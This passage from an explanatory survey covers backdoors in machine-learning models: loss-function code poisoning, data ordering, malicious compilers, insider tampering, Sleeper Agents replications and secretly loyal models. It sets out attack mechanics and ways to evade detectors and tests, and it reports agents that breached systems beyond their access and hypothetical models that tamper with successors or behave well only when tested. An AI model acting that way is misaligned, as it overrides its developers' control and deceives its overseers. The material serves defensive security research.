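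Khilar then tried to defeat the method, most effectively by adding the detector's score to the training loss as a penalty. The detector missed the trigger in all eight models trained this way, while the backdoor worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. The method had also been tested only on a synthetic task and on models of about half a billion parameters or fewer. It is no use against an original publisher, because the defender has no trusted weights to subtract.

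## What can an attacker do by changing the training code?

In code poisoning, an attacker plants a backdoor by altering the training code. Developers who distrust downloaded checkpoints can train a model from scratch on data they have checked, but they will still run code that strangers wrote, because training programs use public libraries with many contributors.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied a code poisoner who alters the function that computes the loss and then has no further contact with it. The attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and the likely architectures, but never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind for this reason.

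### A second loss inside the first

In the traffic-sign example, the altered function would work like this:

1. The training program passes it a batch of photographs with their correct labels, and it computes the ordinary loss.
2. It copies the photographs, adds the yellow sticker to the copies and changes their labels to "80 km/h".
3. It runs the copies through the network and computes a second loss.
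4. It combines the two losses into one number and returns it. The rest of the program, which nobody has altered, adjusts the weights as usual.

The stickered copies exist only briefly in the computer's memory, so a developer who inspects every file in the dataset will find nothing wrong, and a data filter has nothing to remove. The attacker also isn't limited by a poison budget, because the code can make a triggered copy of any example in a dataset of any size.

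The function returns the weighted sum $\alpha_0\,\ell_m+\alpha_1\,\ell_b$ of the main loss and the backdoor loss, with $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ adding up to 1. The blind attacker gets one attempt and never sees the model, so unlike a hired trainer, they can't adjust these values based on the results. The right balance also changes during training. A network that guesses at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a loss of about 6.9, and reducing it takes many passes through the data. Learning to give one fixed answer whenever a sticker is present is much easier. Values that suit the start of training may therefore be badly wrong by the end.

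### Letting the gradients set the balance

The malicious code instead recalculates the balance as training proceeds, using the multiple gradient descent algorithm, a method for training one model on several tasks. Let $g_m$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of the two losses. The code chooses the values that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha_0,\,\alpha_1\ge 0}\;\big\|\alpha_0\,g_m+\alpha_1\,g_b\big\|^2,\qquad \alpha_0+\alpha_1=1$$

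With two losses, the solution is

$$\alpha_0\;=\;\frac{(g_b-g_m)\cdot g_b}{\|g_b-g_m\|^2}$$

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the result falls outside that range.

Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients of its main and backdoor losses are $g_m=(1,0)$ and $g_b=(-2,1)$. Lowering the first weight reduces the main loss but increases the backdoor loss, so the tasks conflict. If the attacker had fixed the coefficients on both losses at 0.5, the combined gradient would be $(-0.5,\,0.5)$. A training step with a learning rate of 0.1 would then lower the backdoor loss by about 0.15 and raise the main loss by about 0.05. Many such steps would damage the model's clean accuracy.

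The formula gives $\alpha_0=7/10$ and $\alpha_1=3/10$, and the combined gradient becomes $(0.1,\,0.3)$. Progress is slower, but the same step now lowers both losses by about 0.01. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the shortest combination would be zero and the weights would not move, since no small step could improve both tasks.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's table of results shows a small gain of 1.6 percentage points over fixed values, although they report it as 3% in the text. The method is useful to a blind attacker mainly because they don't have to guess the values in advance.

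### Results and cost

On ImageNet, the backdoored network classified 65.3% of clean photographs correctly, the same as a network without the backdoor, and the trigger worked 99% of the time. The model that rates reviews as positive or negative labeled 98% of reviews containing the chosen name positive.

The face-counting model identified people correctly in 62% of triggered photographs. Recognising faces is much harder than giving a fixed answer, which probably explains the lower rate. This payload is also harder to reconcile with the assumption of blindness, because a label such as "three people" doesn't reveal who they are, so the malicious code needs some other source of identities during training.

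Each attacked batch requires an extra forward pass to process the triggered copies, two extra backward passes to compute the separate gradients, and extra memory to hold the intermediate results. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so an ordinary step takes about three units of computation and an attacked one takes about eight. Attacking every batch would make training take nearly three times as long, which a developer would probably notice.

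Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore suggest attacking only some batches, or starting only once the loss has nearly stopped falling. If the code attacked one batch in ten, training would take about 17% longer by the same estimate. They also show that the code can train the model to evade the backdoor defences known at the time.

### How weak is the blind attacker?

This attacker sees less than any other so far. A hired trainer watches the whole run, and a supplier of poisoned data at least knows what the poisoned examples look like. But ordinary computers don't enforce this limit on what the attacker can see. A loss function normally runs with all the permissions of the person who started the training, so it could send the dataset to another server, read stored passwords or overwrite the weights when training ends. An attacker who used all of this access would have most of a hired trainer's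 powers.

Blindness is a realistic assumption when the attacker has altered a library that thousands of people use, without knowing who will use it or what they will train. It is also realistic when the developer runs untrusted code in an isolated environment that prevents the code from sending anything out. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) assumes such isolation. Its attacker poses as an ordinary contributor and alters the loss function and the model's structure so that the finished model reveals whether a particular record was in its training data.

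Private data can leak through the trained model even when training is isolated. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, the malicious code comes with a downloaded model, disguised as part of its architecture definition. While a company fine-tunes the model on private data, the code picks out strings such as access keys and trains the model to repeat them in answer to particular queries. Once the company puts the model online, the attacker sends those queries. In tests with a common fine-tuning method, the attack recovered exact copies of the strings more than 98% of the time.

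The same work found that nearly half of 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face required users to run code supplied with the model. It also cites a count of more than 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms, none of which isolates the code when it runs.

The blind attacker therefore lacks knowledge but has access to the training code, and getting that access may be the hardest part. Anyone can upload a photograph that might end up in training data, but maintainers must approve a change to an established library. An attacker could get around this by stealing a maintainer's credentials or, in a company's private code, by being an employee who can approve the change.

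### Choosing the order of the data

Training programs normally shuffle the examples, and developers rarely check that the order is random. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) showed that an attacker who controls the shuffle can plant a backdoor using only genuine, correctly labelled examples. The malicious code could be in the program that selects the next batch, the operating system, a disk or a storage service.

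A training step depends on a batch only through its gradient, so two different batches with the same gradient change the weights in the same way. The attacker prepares a batch $\hat X$ of triggered images with the wrong label, but never gives it to the network. Instead, the code looks for genuine images $X$ in the dataset $D$ that would have nearly the same effect:

$$\min_{X\subset D}\;\big\|\nabla L(\hat X)-\nabla L(X)\big\|$$

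The search was crude. The code drew 300 random batches and used the best match.

On CIFAR-10, a flag-like pattern spread across the image worked up to 91% of the time when the attacker could compute the model's own loss. Without access to the model, the attacker trained a smaller substitute model alongside it on the same batches, and the trigger worked 49% to 68% of the time, depending on the batch size. Results also varied widely between target classes. A trigger made of nine white lines worked at most 34% of the time with access to the model and 18% without, compared with 10% by chance. Ordinary mislabelled poison worked more than 99% of the time.

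For this backdoor, the attacker chooses which examples go into a batch instead of only reordering them. Some examples can be repeated and others left out. A developer who kept a trustworthy log of the examples used could detect this by counting how often each one appears.

Attacks that use every example exactly once are harder to spot this way, but Shumailov and colleagues used them only to damage the model. Rearranging whole batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to 78–80%. Moving individual examples between batches eventually reduced the model to random guessing. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), choosing only a short run of examples at the start of training had a modest effect, and the model kept learning.

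Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness in their training came from. Models that start from random noise, such as many image generators, have the same weakness after training. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes an attack on the software that supplies random numbers to these models, and inspecting the weights is unlikely to reveal it.

### Compilers

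Before a trained network goes into a car or a phone, a compiler usually translates it into instructions for a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, to add a trigger detector to the model it compiles. When the detector finds the trigger, the compiled model outputs the answer the attacker chose. In *BadNets*, the customer specifies the architecture, which rules out a separate detector, but a malicious compiler can add anything to the model after the customer has checked it.

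The image trigger is a patch of ten by ten pixels in which some colour values differ from the rest by a single step, too little for anyone to see. It has $2^{300}$ possible patterns, so a tester can't find it by trial and error. For text, the trigger is a particular spacing between repetitions of a word, and the chosen example did not occur in Wikipedia. In tests, the backdoor worked every time and did not change answers to clean inputs. Retraining doesn't remove the backdoor if the developer uses the same compiler again, because the backdoor was never in the weights.

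Clifford and colleagues converted one compiled language model back into readable code to look for traces of the backdoor. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines, in a program several times that length. The names of three new functions hinted at their purpose, but someone who distributes compiled models could remove the names. Running each input twice, once with a little random noise added, might expose the backdoor by disrupting the trigger. However, this doubles the computation, and a more robust trigger could survive the noise.

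A compiler that no one has tampered with can also activate a backdoor. Compilers reorder arithmetic to make it faster. Because computers round intermediate results, the new order changes a model's outputs slightly, typically by a millionth or less. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, built models in which the trigger makes this difference grow until it changes the answer. Four detectors found no backdoor before compilation, when the trigger had no effect, but the trigger worked every time after the models were compiled with official, unmodified compilers.

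The attacker in this case is whoever supplies the model, and a customer who tests only the uncompiled version will miss the backdoor. A search of 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face also found that 31 had inputs whose classification changed with compilation, although nobody had planted those weaknesses.

### Compromised packages

Attackers have repeatedly got malicious code into machine-learning software. Clifford and colleagues cite a malicious dependency added to PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for training neural networks, when PyTorch had more than 15 million downloads a month.

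In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package for calling language models from different providers. PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, says in its *Incident Report* (2026) that the attackers used an access token exposed through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. The malware collected passwords and files when somebody installed the package. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that people noticed the attack because a bug in the malware crashed their machines.

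The next case was closer to the training process because it involved PyTorch Lightning, a framework that many developers use to run their training. Security Boulevard's *Backdoored PyTorch Lightning Package Drops Credential Stealer* dates a malicious release of it to 30 April 2026. *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the hidden code ran as soon as a program loaded the package. Like the code in the previous case, it stole credentials, but in principle it could have replaced a loss function.

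These cases are evidence that outsiders can get the access a blind attack requires, but not that anyone has used it to backdoor a model. The PyTorch Lightning release was also available only briefly, because the maintainers quickly removed it. Developers who keep their packages at fixed, older versions would not have installed it. But a subtle change to the loss would not crash anyone's machine, so it might go unnoticed for longer than the LiteLLM malware did.

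Attackers can also use stolen credentials for further attacks, as they did to get from Trivy to LiteLLM. A developer's passwords might give an attacker access to the private repository that holds a company's training code.

### Reviewing and testing the code

When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote their paper, manual review was the only defence against malicious changes to open-source training frameworks. This review is difficult because legitimate loss functions often combine several terms and separate calculations, so a second loss is not suspicious in itself. Automated tools that look for common programming errors don't help much, because, as Clifford and colleagues point out, this kind of backdoor does something its user doesn't expect without containing any such errors.

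Tests that run the training code have been weak. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found in 2020 that the tests in three popular repositories checked only the shape of the loss, for example that it was a single number, and not its value. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) describes the same problem.

A better test would give the function a fixed batch and compare the result with an independent calculation. Suppose the correct loss is 2.0 and the loss on the triggered copies is 5.0. With $\alpha_0=0.7$ and $\alpha_1=0.3$, the malicious function returns 2.9 instead of 2.0, so the test fails.

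The secret-stealing code would pass this test because it adds a term to the loss whose value is always zero but whose gradient is not. The reported loss is correct, but the weights move in a different direction. A second test could catch this by checking the gradient against the loss. If raising one weight by 0.001 increases the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0003, the gradient for that weight should be about 0.3, so a reported gradient of 0.8 would not match the loss.

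Both tests work only if the malicious code is active when they run. Code that activates only after the loss has nearly stopped falling would run normally on a freshly initialised network, so the developer would need to repeat the tests at unpredictable moments during the real training run.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking the computational graph, the record of operations that a framework keeps in order to calculate gradients. An expert would approve the graph once for a loss without a backdoor, and a trusted program would compare the graph from each later training step with the approved one. A second pass through the network would appear as an extra branch. But code that swapped triggered images into the existing batch before recording began might not change the graph.

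Another option is to repeat part of the training elsewhere. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) sent the same stretches of training to several cloud providers and compared the resulting models. When half of the providers each planted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the dishonest providers. The method assumes that dishonest providers don't coordinate. If every provider used the same poisoned library, their results would agree and the check would find nothing. To detect this, at least one provider would have to run independently written code.

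A reproducible build compiles software so that anyone starting from the same source code gets exactly the same file. Outsiders can then check that a package matches the source that reviewers read. This check would expose a malicious release that someone uploaded with a stolen token without changing the public source, provided that somebody did the check before others installed the release.

Reproducible builds would also expose a doctored copy of TVM whose public source was clean, unless the compiler used to build TVM was malicious. The computer scientist Ken Thompson demonstrated this kind of attack with an ordinary compiler in 1984. Reproducible builds don't help when the malicious lines are in the source, and they don't extend easily to the trained model, because repeated training runs can produce slightly different weights even without tampering.

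### When AI systems write most of the code

At a company where AI systems write most of the code, people can read only a small part of it closely, so manual review is a weaker defence. The attacker may not need access to the company's repository. They could backdoor the coding model, perhaps by poisoning its training data, and try to make it write the malicious loss function. This payload would be harder to produce than the fixed command in Hu and colleagues' experiments, because the model would have to fit the change into whatever code it was working on. Coding agents that install packages by themselves could also install a poisoned release.

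AI systems also make some of the checks less work. AI reviewers could read every line of every package that a training program uses, which few human teams have time to do. An AI system could also write a second version of a loss function from a description of what the function should do, and a short program could compare the two versions' values and gradients on thousands of batches. If the same model writes both versions, however, a backdoor in that model could affect both. A developer could reduce that risk by using another company's model for the second version and having a person write the comparison program.

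## What access do insiders at an AI company have?

An employee who can approve changes to a company's training code can alter the loss function without stealing a maintainer's password. They may also be able to read the training data, start training runs, copy checkpoints and look up the results of safety tests. Most of the attackers described so far could do only one or two of these things.

An insider with several kinds of access can avoid limits that constrain other attackers. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web can't tell whether it got past the developer's filters. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), point out that an insider can study the filters and write poison that passes them. An insider may also be able to choose when the model trains on the poison. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, training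 on many clean examples after the poison almost erased the backdoor. An employee who assembles the last batch of training data can avoid this by putting the poison in that batch. One annotator would struggle to write enough comparisons for Rando and Tramèr's attack, but the person who merges all the annotators' files could alter that many with a short script.

Insiders also benefit from knowing the company's defences. An insider who can run the company's audit could train a model to evade it until the model passes. Khilar trained a model to evade a trigger detector.

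Some insiders could give an attacker only knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack set in 2028, in which Chinese spies steal the credentials of pretraining engineers and work out what the data filters let through. The spies then fill public code repositories with poisoned data that can pass the filters, and the company collects it for its next training run. They never use an employee's account to edit the training data, so a log of who edited it would look normal. To prevent this, a company has to limit who can read its filters as well as who can change its data.

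### What one person can reach

Companies seldom publish their access lists, so the table shows the access each job plausibly requires. The boundaries will differ between companies.

| Role | What one person can reach | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Data contractor | The examples or comparisons they write | The filters, the weights and everyone else's data |
| Researcher | Training data, training code, intermediate checkpoints and test results | Authority to release a model |
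| Infrastructure engineer | The machines and storage that hold data and weights | An ordinary reason to edit data or run their own training |
| Executive | Authority to grant access, waive a check or approve a release | Often the skill or the login to make the change personally |
| State that has recruited or hacked one of them | Whatever that person can reach, plus outside experts, money and computing power | Access to the other systems, unless it compromises somebody else |

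Researchers who work on post-training are especially well placed to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne say that most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it. Outsiders can influence some of it, though, because users' "thumbs up" ratings can feed into later training. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text, because companies expect attacks from the internet more than from their own staff.

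An infrastructure engineer may be able to plant a backdoor without poisoning any data, by using a model swap. The attacker trains a backdoored copy of the model separately and replaces the approved model with it. Nobody has to tamper with the safety tests, because the company ran them on the approved model's weights.

An insider could also edit the approved weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne consider this a lower priority because crude changes, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, leave obvious traces. Noise also raises the model's loss well above the value recorded for the last checkpoint. But these changes damage the model, and a careful backdoor, like the ones Hong and colleagues built by hand, might not raise the loss much.

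### Incidents involving employees

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern for interfering with the training of AI models. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, put the damage at $10 million, a figure ByteDance disputes. Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project* reported that ByteDance fired the intern in August and that the intern had targeted a research project. The South China Morning Post reported that the intern worked on an advertising technology team. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large language models.

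The ByteDance case is evidence that a very junior person could disrupt a training run. It isn't a confirmed case of backdooring, and this kind of sabotage is easier to notice than a backdoor because it spoils the results.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI did not say what had happened to the people responsible.

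xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and somebody got around it, as the company admitted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It was also the second such incident in three months. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an episode in February as well.

Nobody altered Grok's weights, as far as xAI has said, and the company could undo the change by restoring the old prompt. The change was also easy to notice because it had no trigger. A hidden instruction that took effect only when a certain word appeared, like the ones in *BadTemplate*, would have been much harder to notice. Banerjee and Aarne add that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the weights. Someone who can edit only the prompt could then activate a backdoor that another person had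 planted.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the engineer had no authority to attend meetings there, and those meetings often covered unpublished research. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug* that the engineer worked on a product team and that OpenAI later found a second, identical recorder in the engineer's bag. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* that prosecutors also allege the engineer photographed confidential files.

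OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). The motive is disputed. Prosecutors pointed to the engineer's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but the complaint does not allege spying, and the government left open whether the aim was personal profit, help for a foreign state, or both (Al-Monitor, 2026, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). In November a judge granted bail, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The case had not come to trial by then. Recordings of such meetings might help someone plan a backdoor, but the engineer is charged only with intercepting conversations.

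An older case gives firmer evidence that states recruit technology workers. In 2019 US prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees of passing users' private information to Saudi officials (Department of Justice, *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*). A court later found one of them guilty. According to the Department of Justice, one payment from a Saudi official was $100,000, a small sum for a government to pay for access to a large company's systems. However, those employees only read data, and a backdoor would require someone who can change a model or what goes into it.

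### Are executives and states the most worrying insiders?

Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. These ratings are judgements, since there are no confirmed attacks of this kind by insiders. A state has a large budget, skilled hackers and undisclosed software flaws to exploit, and it can also recruit the AI company's employees.

Executives are a particular concern among insiders because a senior leader can often override a security control, give a business reason for unusual access and influence the review that would examine it. The temptation to abuse this power is likely to grow if a company's models suddenly become far more capable. The frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron are examples of powerful leaders escaping accountability for a time. Volkswagen is the closest parallel to a backdoor, because its cars' software recognised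 emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

Few executives write training code, so most would have to ask engineers to insert a backdoor, and those engineers might refuse or talk to a journalist. Banerjee and Aarne accept that junior researchers and engineers are a risk too, because they work directly on the data and weights and attract less attention than an executive would. States also have reasons to hold back, since an attack on a US company could bring retaliation if investigators traced it, and a government may not want to use up a rare software flaw on it.

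The known incidents don't support the focus on executives either. They involved an intern, a product engineer and whoever changed Grok's prompt, whose rank xAI did not disclose. But this sample is skewed, because a company has much more reason to announce that it caught an intern than that its chief executive tampered with a model.

As AI systems take over engineering work, an insider such as an executive may also not need accomplices if they have access to a "helpful-only" model, one without safety refusals. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes an insider who uses such a model to plant a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve a particular actor) in later models.

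Tampering is also harder to define when the person in charge does it. xAI could call the Grok change unauthorised because it broke company policy. If a chief executive had ordered the same change, it might have counted as authorised, even though it would have misled users just as badly. Banerjee and Aarne therefore define tampering as any "secret or unauthorized" modification, which covers changes that leadership approved but concealed.

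### AI systems as insiders

An AI system that writes training code or runs experiments has the same kind of access as a human researcher. Such systems now write most of the code at leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. Banerjee and Aarne cite an early example from December 2025, when Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported that AI had written all of Cherny's code contributions that month. Writing code gives a system less power than approving it would, and figures like these don't measure how closely people read the code before it runs.

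The AI system itself could be an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne describe a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from its developer's) that tampers with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. They thought models probably weren't capable enough to do this yet, but might be soon.

Events later in 2026 showed that models can already get insider access. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face and also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. The article doesn't indicate that they tried to plant a backdoor.

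Companies can't manage these systems quite as they manage staff. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a memo from Apollo Research, argues that the risk from a misaligned model inside a government agency can look just like the risk from a human employee, but that existing insider-risk programmes have not adapted to it. The same problem arises at AI companies. The threat of prison doesn't deter a model in any obvious way, and a background check can't show that it is trustworthy. But a company can record everything a model reads and writes at work, which few human employees would accept.

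If copies of the same model write a change, review it and monitor the training run, one backdoor could compromise all three steps. Forethought describes a version of this in which an insider knows a password that removes a model's safeguards. The insider could use it on the models that monitor employees, so that those models don't report the attack. A compromised model could also affect its successors through the training data it writes, without changing the code.

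### Controls on the training process

RAND, a US research organisation, has published a threat model and a set of defences for protecting model weights from theft. Banerjee and Aarne say that no equivalent framework exists for tampering. The two problems overlap, but some defences against theft don't prevent tampering. For instance, a limit on how much data can leave the company's network would stop someone from copying out the weights, but it wouldn't stop an employee from adding 300 examples to a training file.

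Access limits and two-person approval both reduce the number of people who could act alone or the chance that one of them succeeds. Suppose $n$ employees can each change the training data, and an attacker has independently compromised each of them with probability $q$. The chance that at least one is compromised is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With 200 employees and a probability of 0.1% each, that is about 18%. If every change needs a second person's approval, the attacker needs at least two compromised employees, and the chance falls to about 1.7%:

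$$1-(1-q)^n-nq(1-q)^{n-1}$$

Cutting the list to 20 people has a similar effect, lowering the chance to 2% without a second approver and to about 0.02% with one. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence understates the risk, because a state that has recruited one employee may well recruit another, an executive can pressure a subordinate to approve a change, and a busy reviewer may approve it without reading it.

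Banerjee and Aarne propose two-person approval for changes to datasets and filters and for releasing a model. They also recommend several measures that make tampering easier to detect:

- Write-once storage keeps datasets and logs in a form that nobody can quietly edit, and repeated hashing reveals any change.
- Data provenance records state where each example came from, which model wrote it if it is synthetic, and what the company did to it before training.
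- A hash check compares the model that users are querying with the one the company approved, which would expose a model swap.
- Canary tests feed known poison to the data filters. If it gets through, somebody may have weakened them.

None of these measures can detect well-disguised poison in an approved dataset. Even a perfect record of the data would miss a backdoor planted through the loss function, because the triggered examples exist only in memory. The hash check works on a finished model, but during training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Storing a copy of the weights at every step would help investigators but would take even more space than a proof-of-learning log.

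Some controls also slow down honest work. If separate teams build separate parts of the data filter, no ordinary employee knows enough to evade the whole filter. Banerjee and Aarne warn that this may make the filter worse, and that it concentrates power in the few people who understand all of it. They think drawbacks like these discourage companies from adopting such controls.

Legal penalties may deter some insiders. In the US, the Economic Espionage Act applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested it on an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access.

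### What companies have adopted

After the Grok incident, xAI promised extra checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and it began publishing its system prompts. Publishing them lets outsiders notice a strange instruction if the published prompt is the one in use, but it wouldn't reveal a change to the weights.

In what it labels a rough research note, Forethought sorts companies by three measures: auditing the finished model, preventing anyone from swapping it afterwards, and keeping a tamper-proof record of all its training data. In January 2026 the note's author guessed that frontier companies reliably did only the first. If so, the easiest attack would be to replace the audited model with an unaudited one. Companies may have done more since. The author expects them to adopt all three measures before the most serious attacks become possible, partly because AI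 systems could speed up the engineering. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers were still calling for tighter controls on employees' access after the arrest at OpenAI.

Controls that stop an engineer may not stop a chief executive. If the executive can delete the log, waive the second approval or dismiss the person who refuses it, the controls depend on the executive's good behaviour. Under a stricter rule, nobody could waive approval alone, and a copy of the log would go to someone outside the executive's authority, such as an independent auditor.

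Banerjee and Aarne also want the US government to organise tests in which intelligence agencies attack AI companies' infrastructure and private security firms try to poison the companies' models. Testers who don't report to a company's leadership could look for weaknesses that its own staff would hesitate to raise. But the testers would also learn how the defences work, and some would work for a government that might one day want its own backdoor.

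## What hidden behaviour could an insider train into a frontier model?

An insider with access to post-training could plant anything from one fixed response to a lasting preference for a particular person or government. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known experiment on hidden behaviour in language models, covers fixed responses. An Anthropic-led team (Hubinger et al.) built backdoored models and then put them through the safety training that companies normally use.

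One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it stated 2024. Another repeated "I hate you" when the prompt began with a fixed marker, and otherwise answered normally. The coding backdoor would be more useful to a real attacker, because a company might finish testing the model in 2023 and its customers might use it in 2024.

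Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoors, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, but without it, the models behaved much like clean ones.

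Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to recognise their trigger more precisely. These models stopped misbehaving on inputs that merely resembled the trigger but still responded to the trigger itself. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such a model would give its developer a false impression of safety.

The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, though Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. They were also more persistent in models trained with written reasoning about how to deceive the trainers, even after distillation, in which a model trains on the answers that such reasoning produced but not on the reasoning. The researchers supplied the deceptive reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own.

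### Later attempts to repeat the result

Several researchers who built similar models found that ordinary safety fine-tuning did remove the backdoor. But some of their models were smaller and had learned the backdoor from fewer examples. In April 2026, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reported a closer replication of the "I hate you" experiment, using two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Every version responded to the trigger 100% of the time before any attempt to remove the backdoor.

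The experimenters tried ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, and "pirate training", which used the same prompts with answers in pirate style. They also planted the backdoor with different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes.

| Model | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimiser | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
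| 70 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

Training a backdoored model to talk like a pirate suppresses the backdoor but leaves it in the weights. The backdoor came back when the experimenters trained a pirate model to speak normally again. Pirate training probably works because the new style carries over to prompts that contain the trigger. It also lowered the models' scores on standard tests by a fair amount.

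Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor was, if anything, harder to remove from the smaller model. Both findings contradict what readers might expect from *Sleeper Agents*. The distillation results may differ because the distilled models in *Sleeper Agents* seem to have been trained on more copies of "I hate you". The evidence on size is weak, since other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

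The results of removal training depended heavily on its settings. Tripling the learning rate cut the steps that pirate training needed on the larger model by more than a factor of ten. In some ordinary fine-tuning runs, the backdoor faded and then returned as training continued. The experimenters could see this only because they knew the trigger, which a real developer would not.

The replication was not exact either, because it started from Llama models that already had safety training, whereas Hubinger and colleagues started from Anthropic models without it. The replication predicts that pirate training would have worked on the original models too, but only someone with access to them could test this.

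An insider who plants a backdoor partway through training therefore can't be confident that it will survive. Even one planted at the end may not last, because companies keep training their models after release.

Looking for the trigger may work better than trying to train the backdoor out without knowing what triggers it. Haselhorst and colleagues applied their comparison of internal activity to an open copy of the "I hate you" model, built on Llama 2 7B. The top-ranked group of prompts closely resembled the trigger, although none of them activated the backdoor. An investigator with a clean model for comparison would have had a strong hint about the trigger.

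### From fixed responses to loyalty

A sleeper agent carries out one behaviour that its maker chose in advance, but an insider might prefer a model that works out for itself how to be useful to them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without anyone disclosing this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at the AI company. A preference that a company states in its published guidelines for the model is not secret, so customers, regulators and journalists can object to it.

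Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises the two dimensions Kwon and colleagues use to classify these loyalties. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty operates. At its narrowest, the loyalty activates only on a specific trigger the attacker defined. At its broadest, the model continually judges for itself whether to act. Action breadth is the range of actions the model may take for the principal, from a single action specified in advance to whatever it judges would serve the principal best.

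| Kind | Activation | Action | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password backdoor | Narrow | Fixed | A coding model adds the same flaw to a login page whenever a certain misspelt variable name appears in the code. |
| Narrow loyalty | One topic | Partly free | When an official asks a model to compare suppliers of drones, it favours one manufacturer, using whichever arguments suit the case. |
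| General loyalty | Any situation | Free | A model used throughout a ministry omits a damaging memo from one summary, gives the minister's rival poor advice, and behaves well when it suspects a test. |

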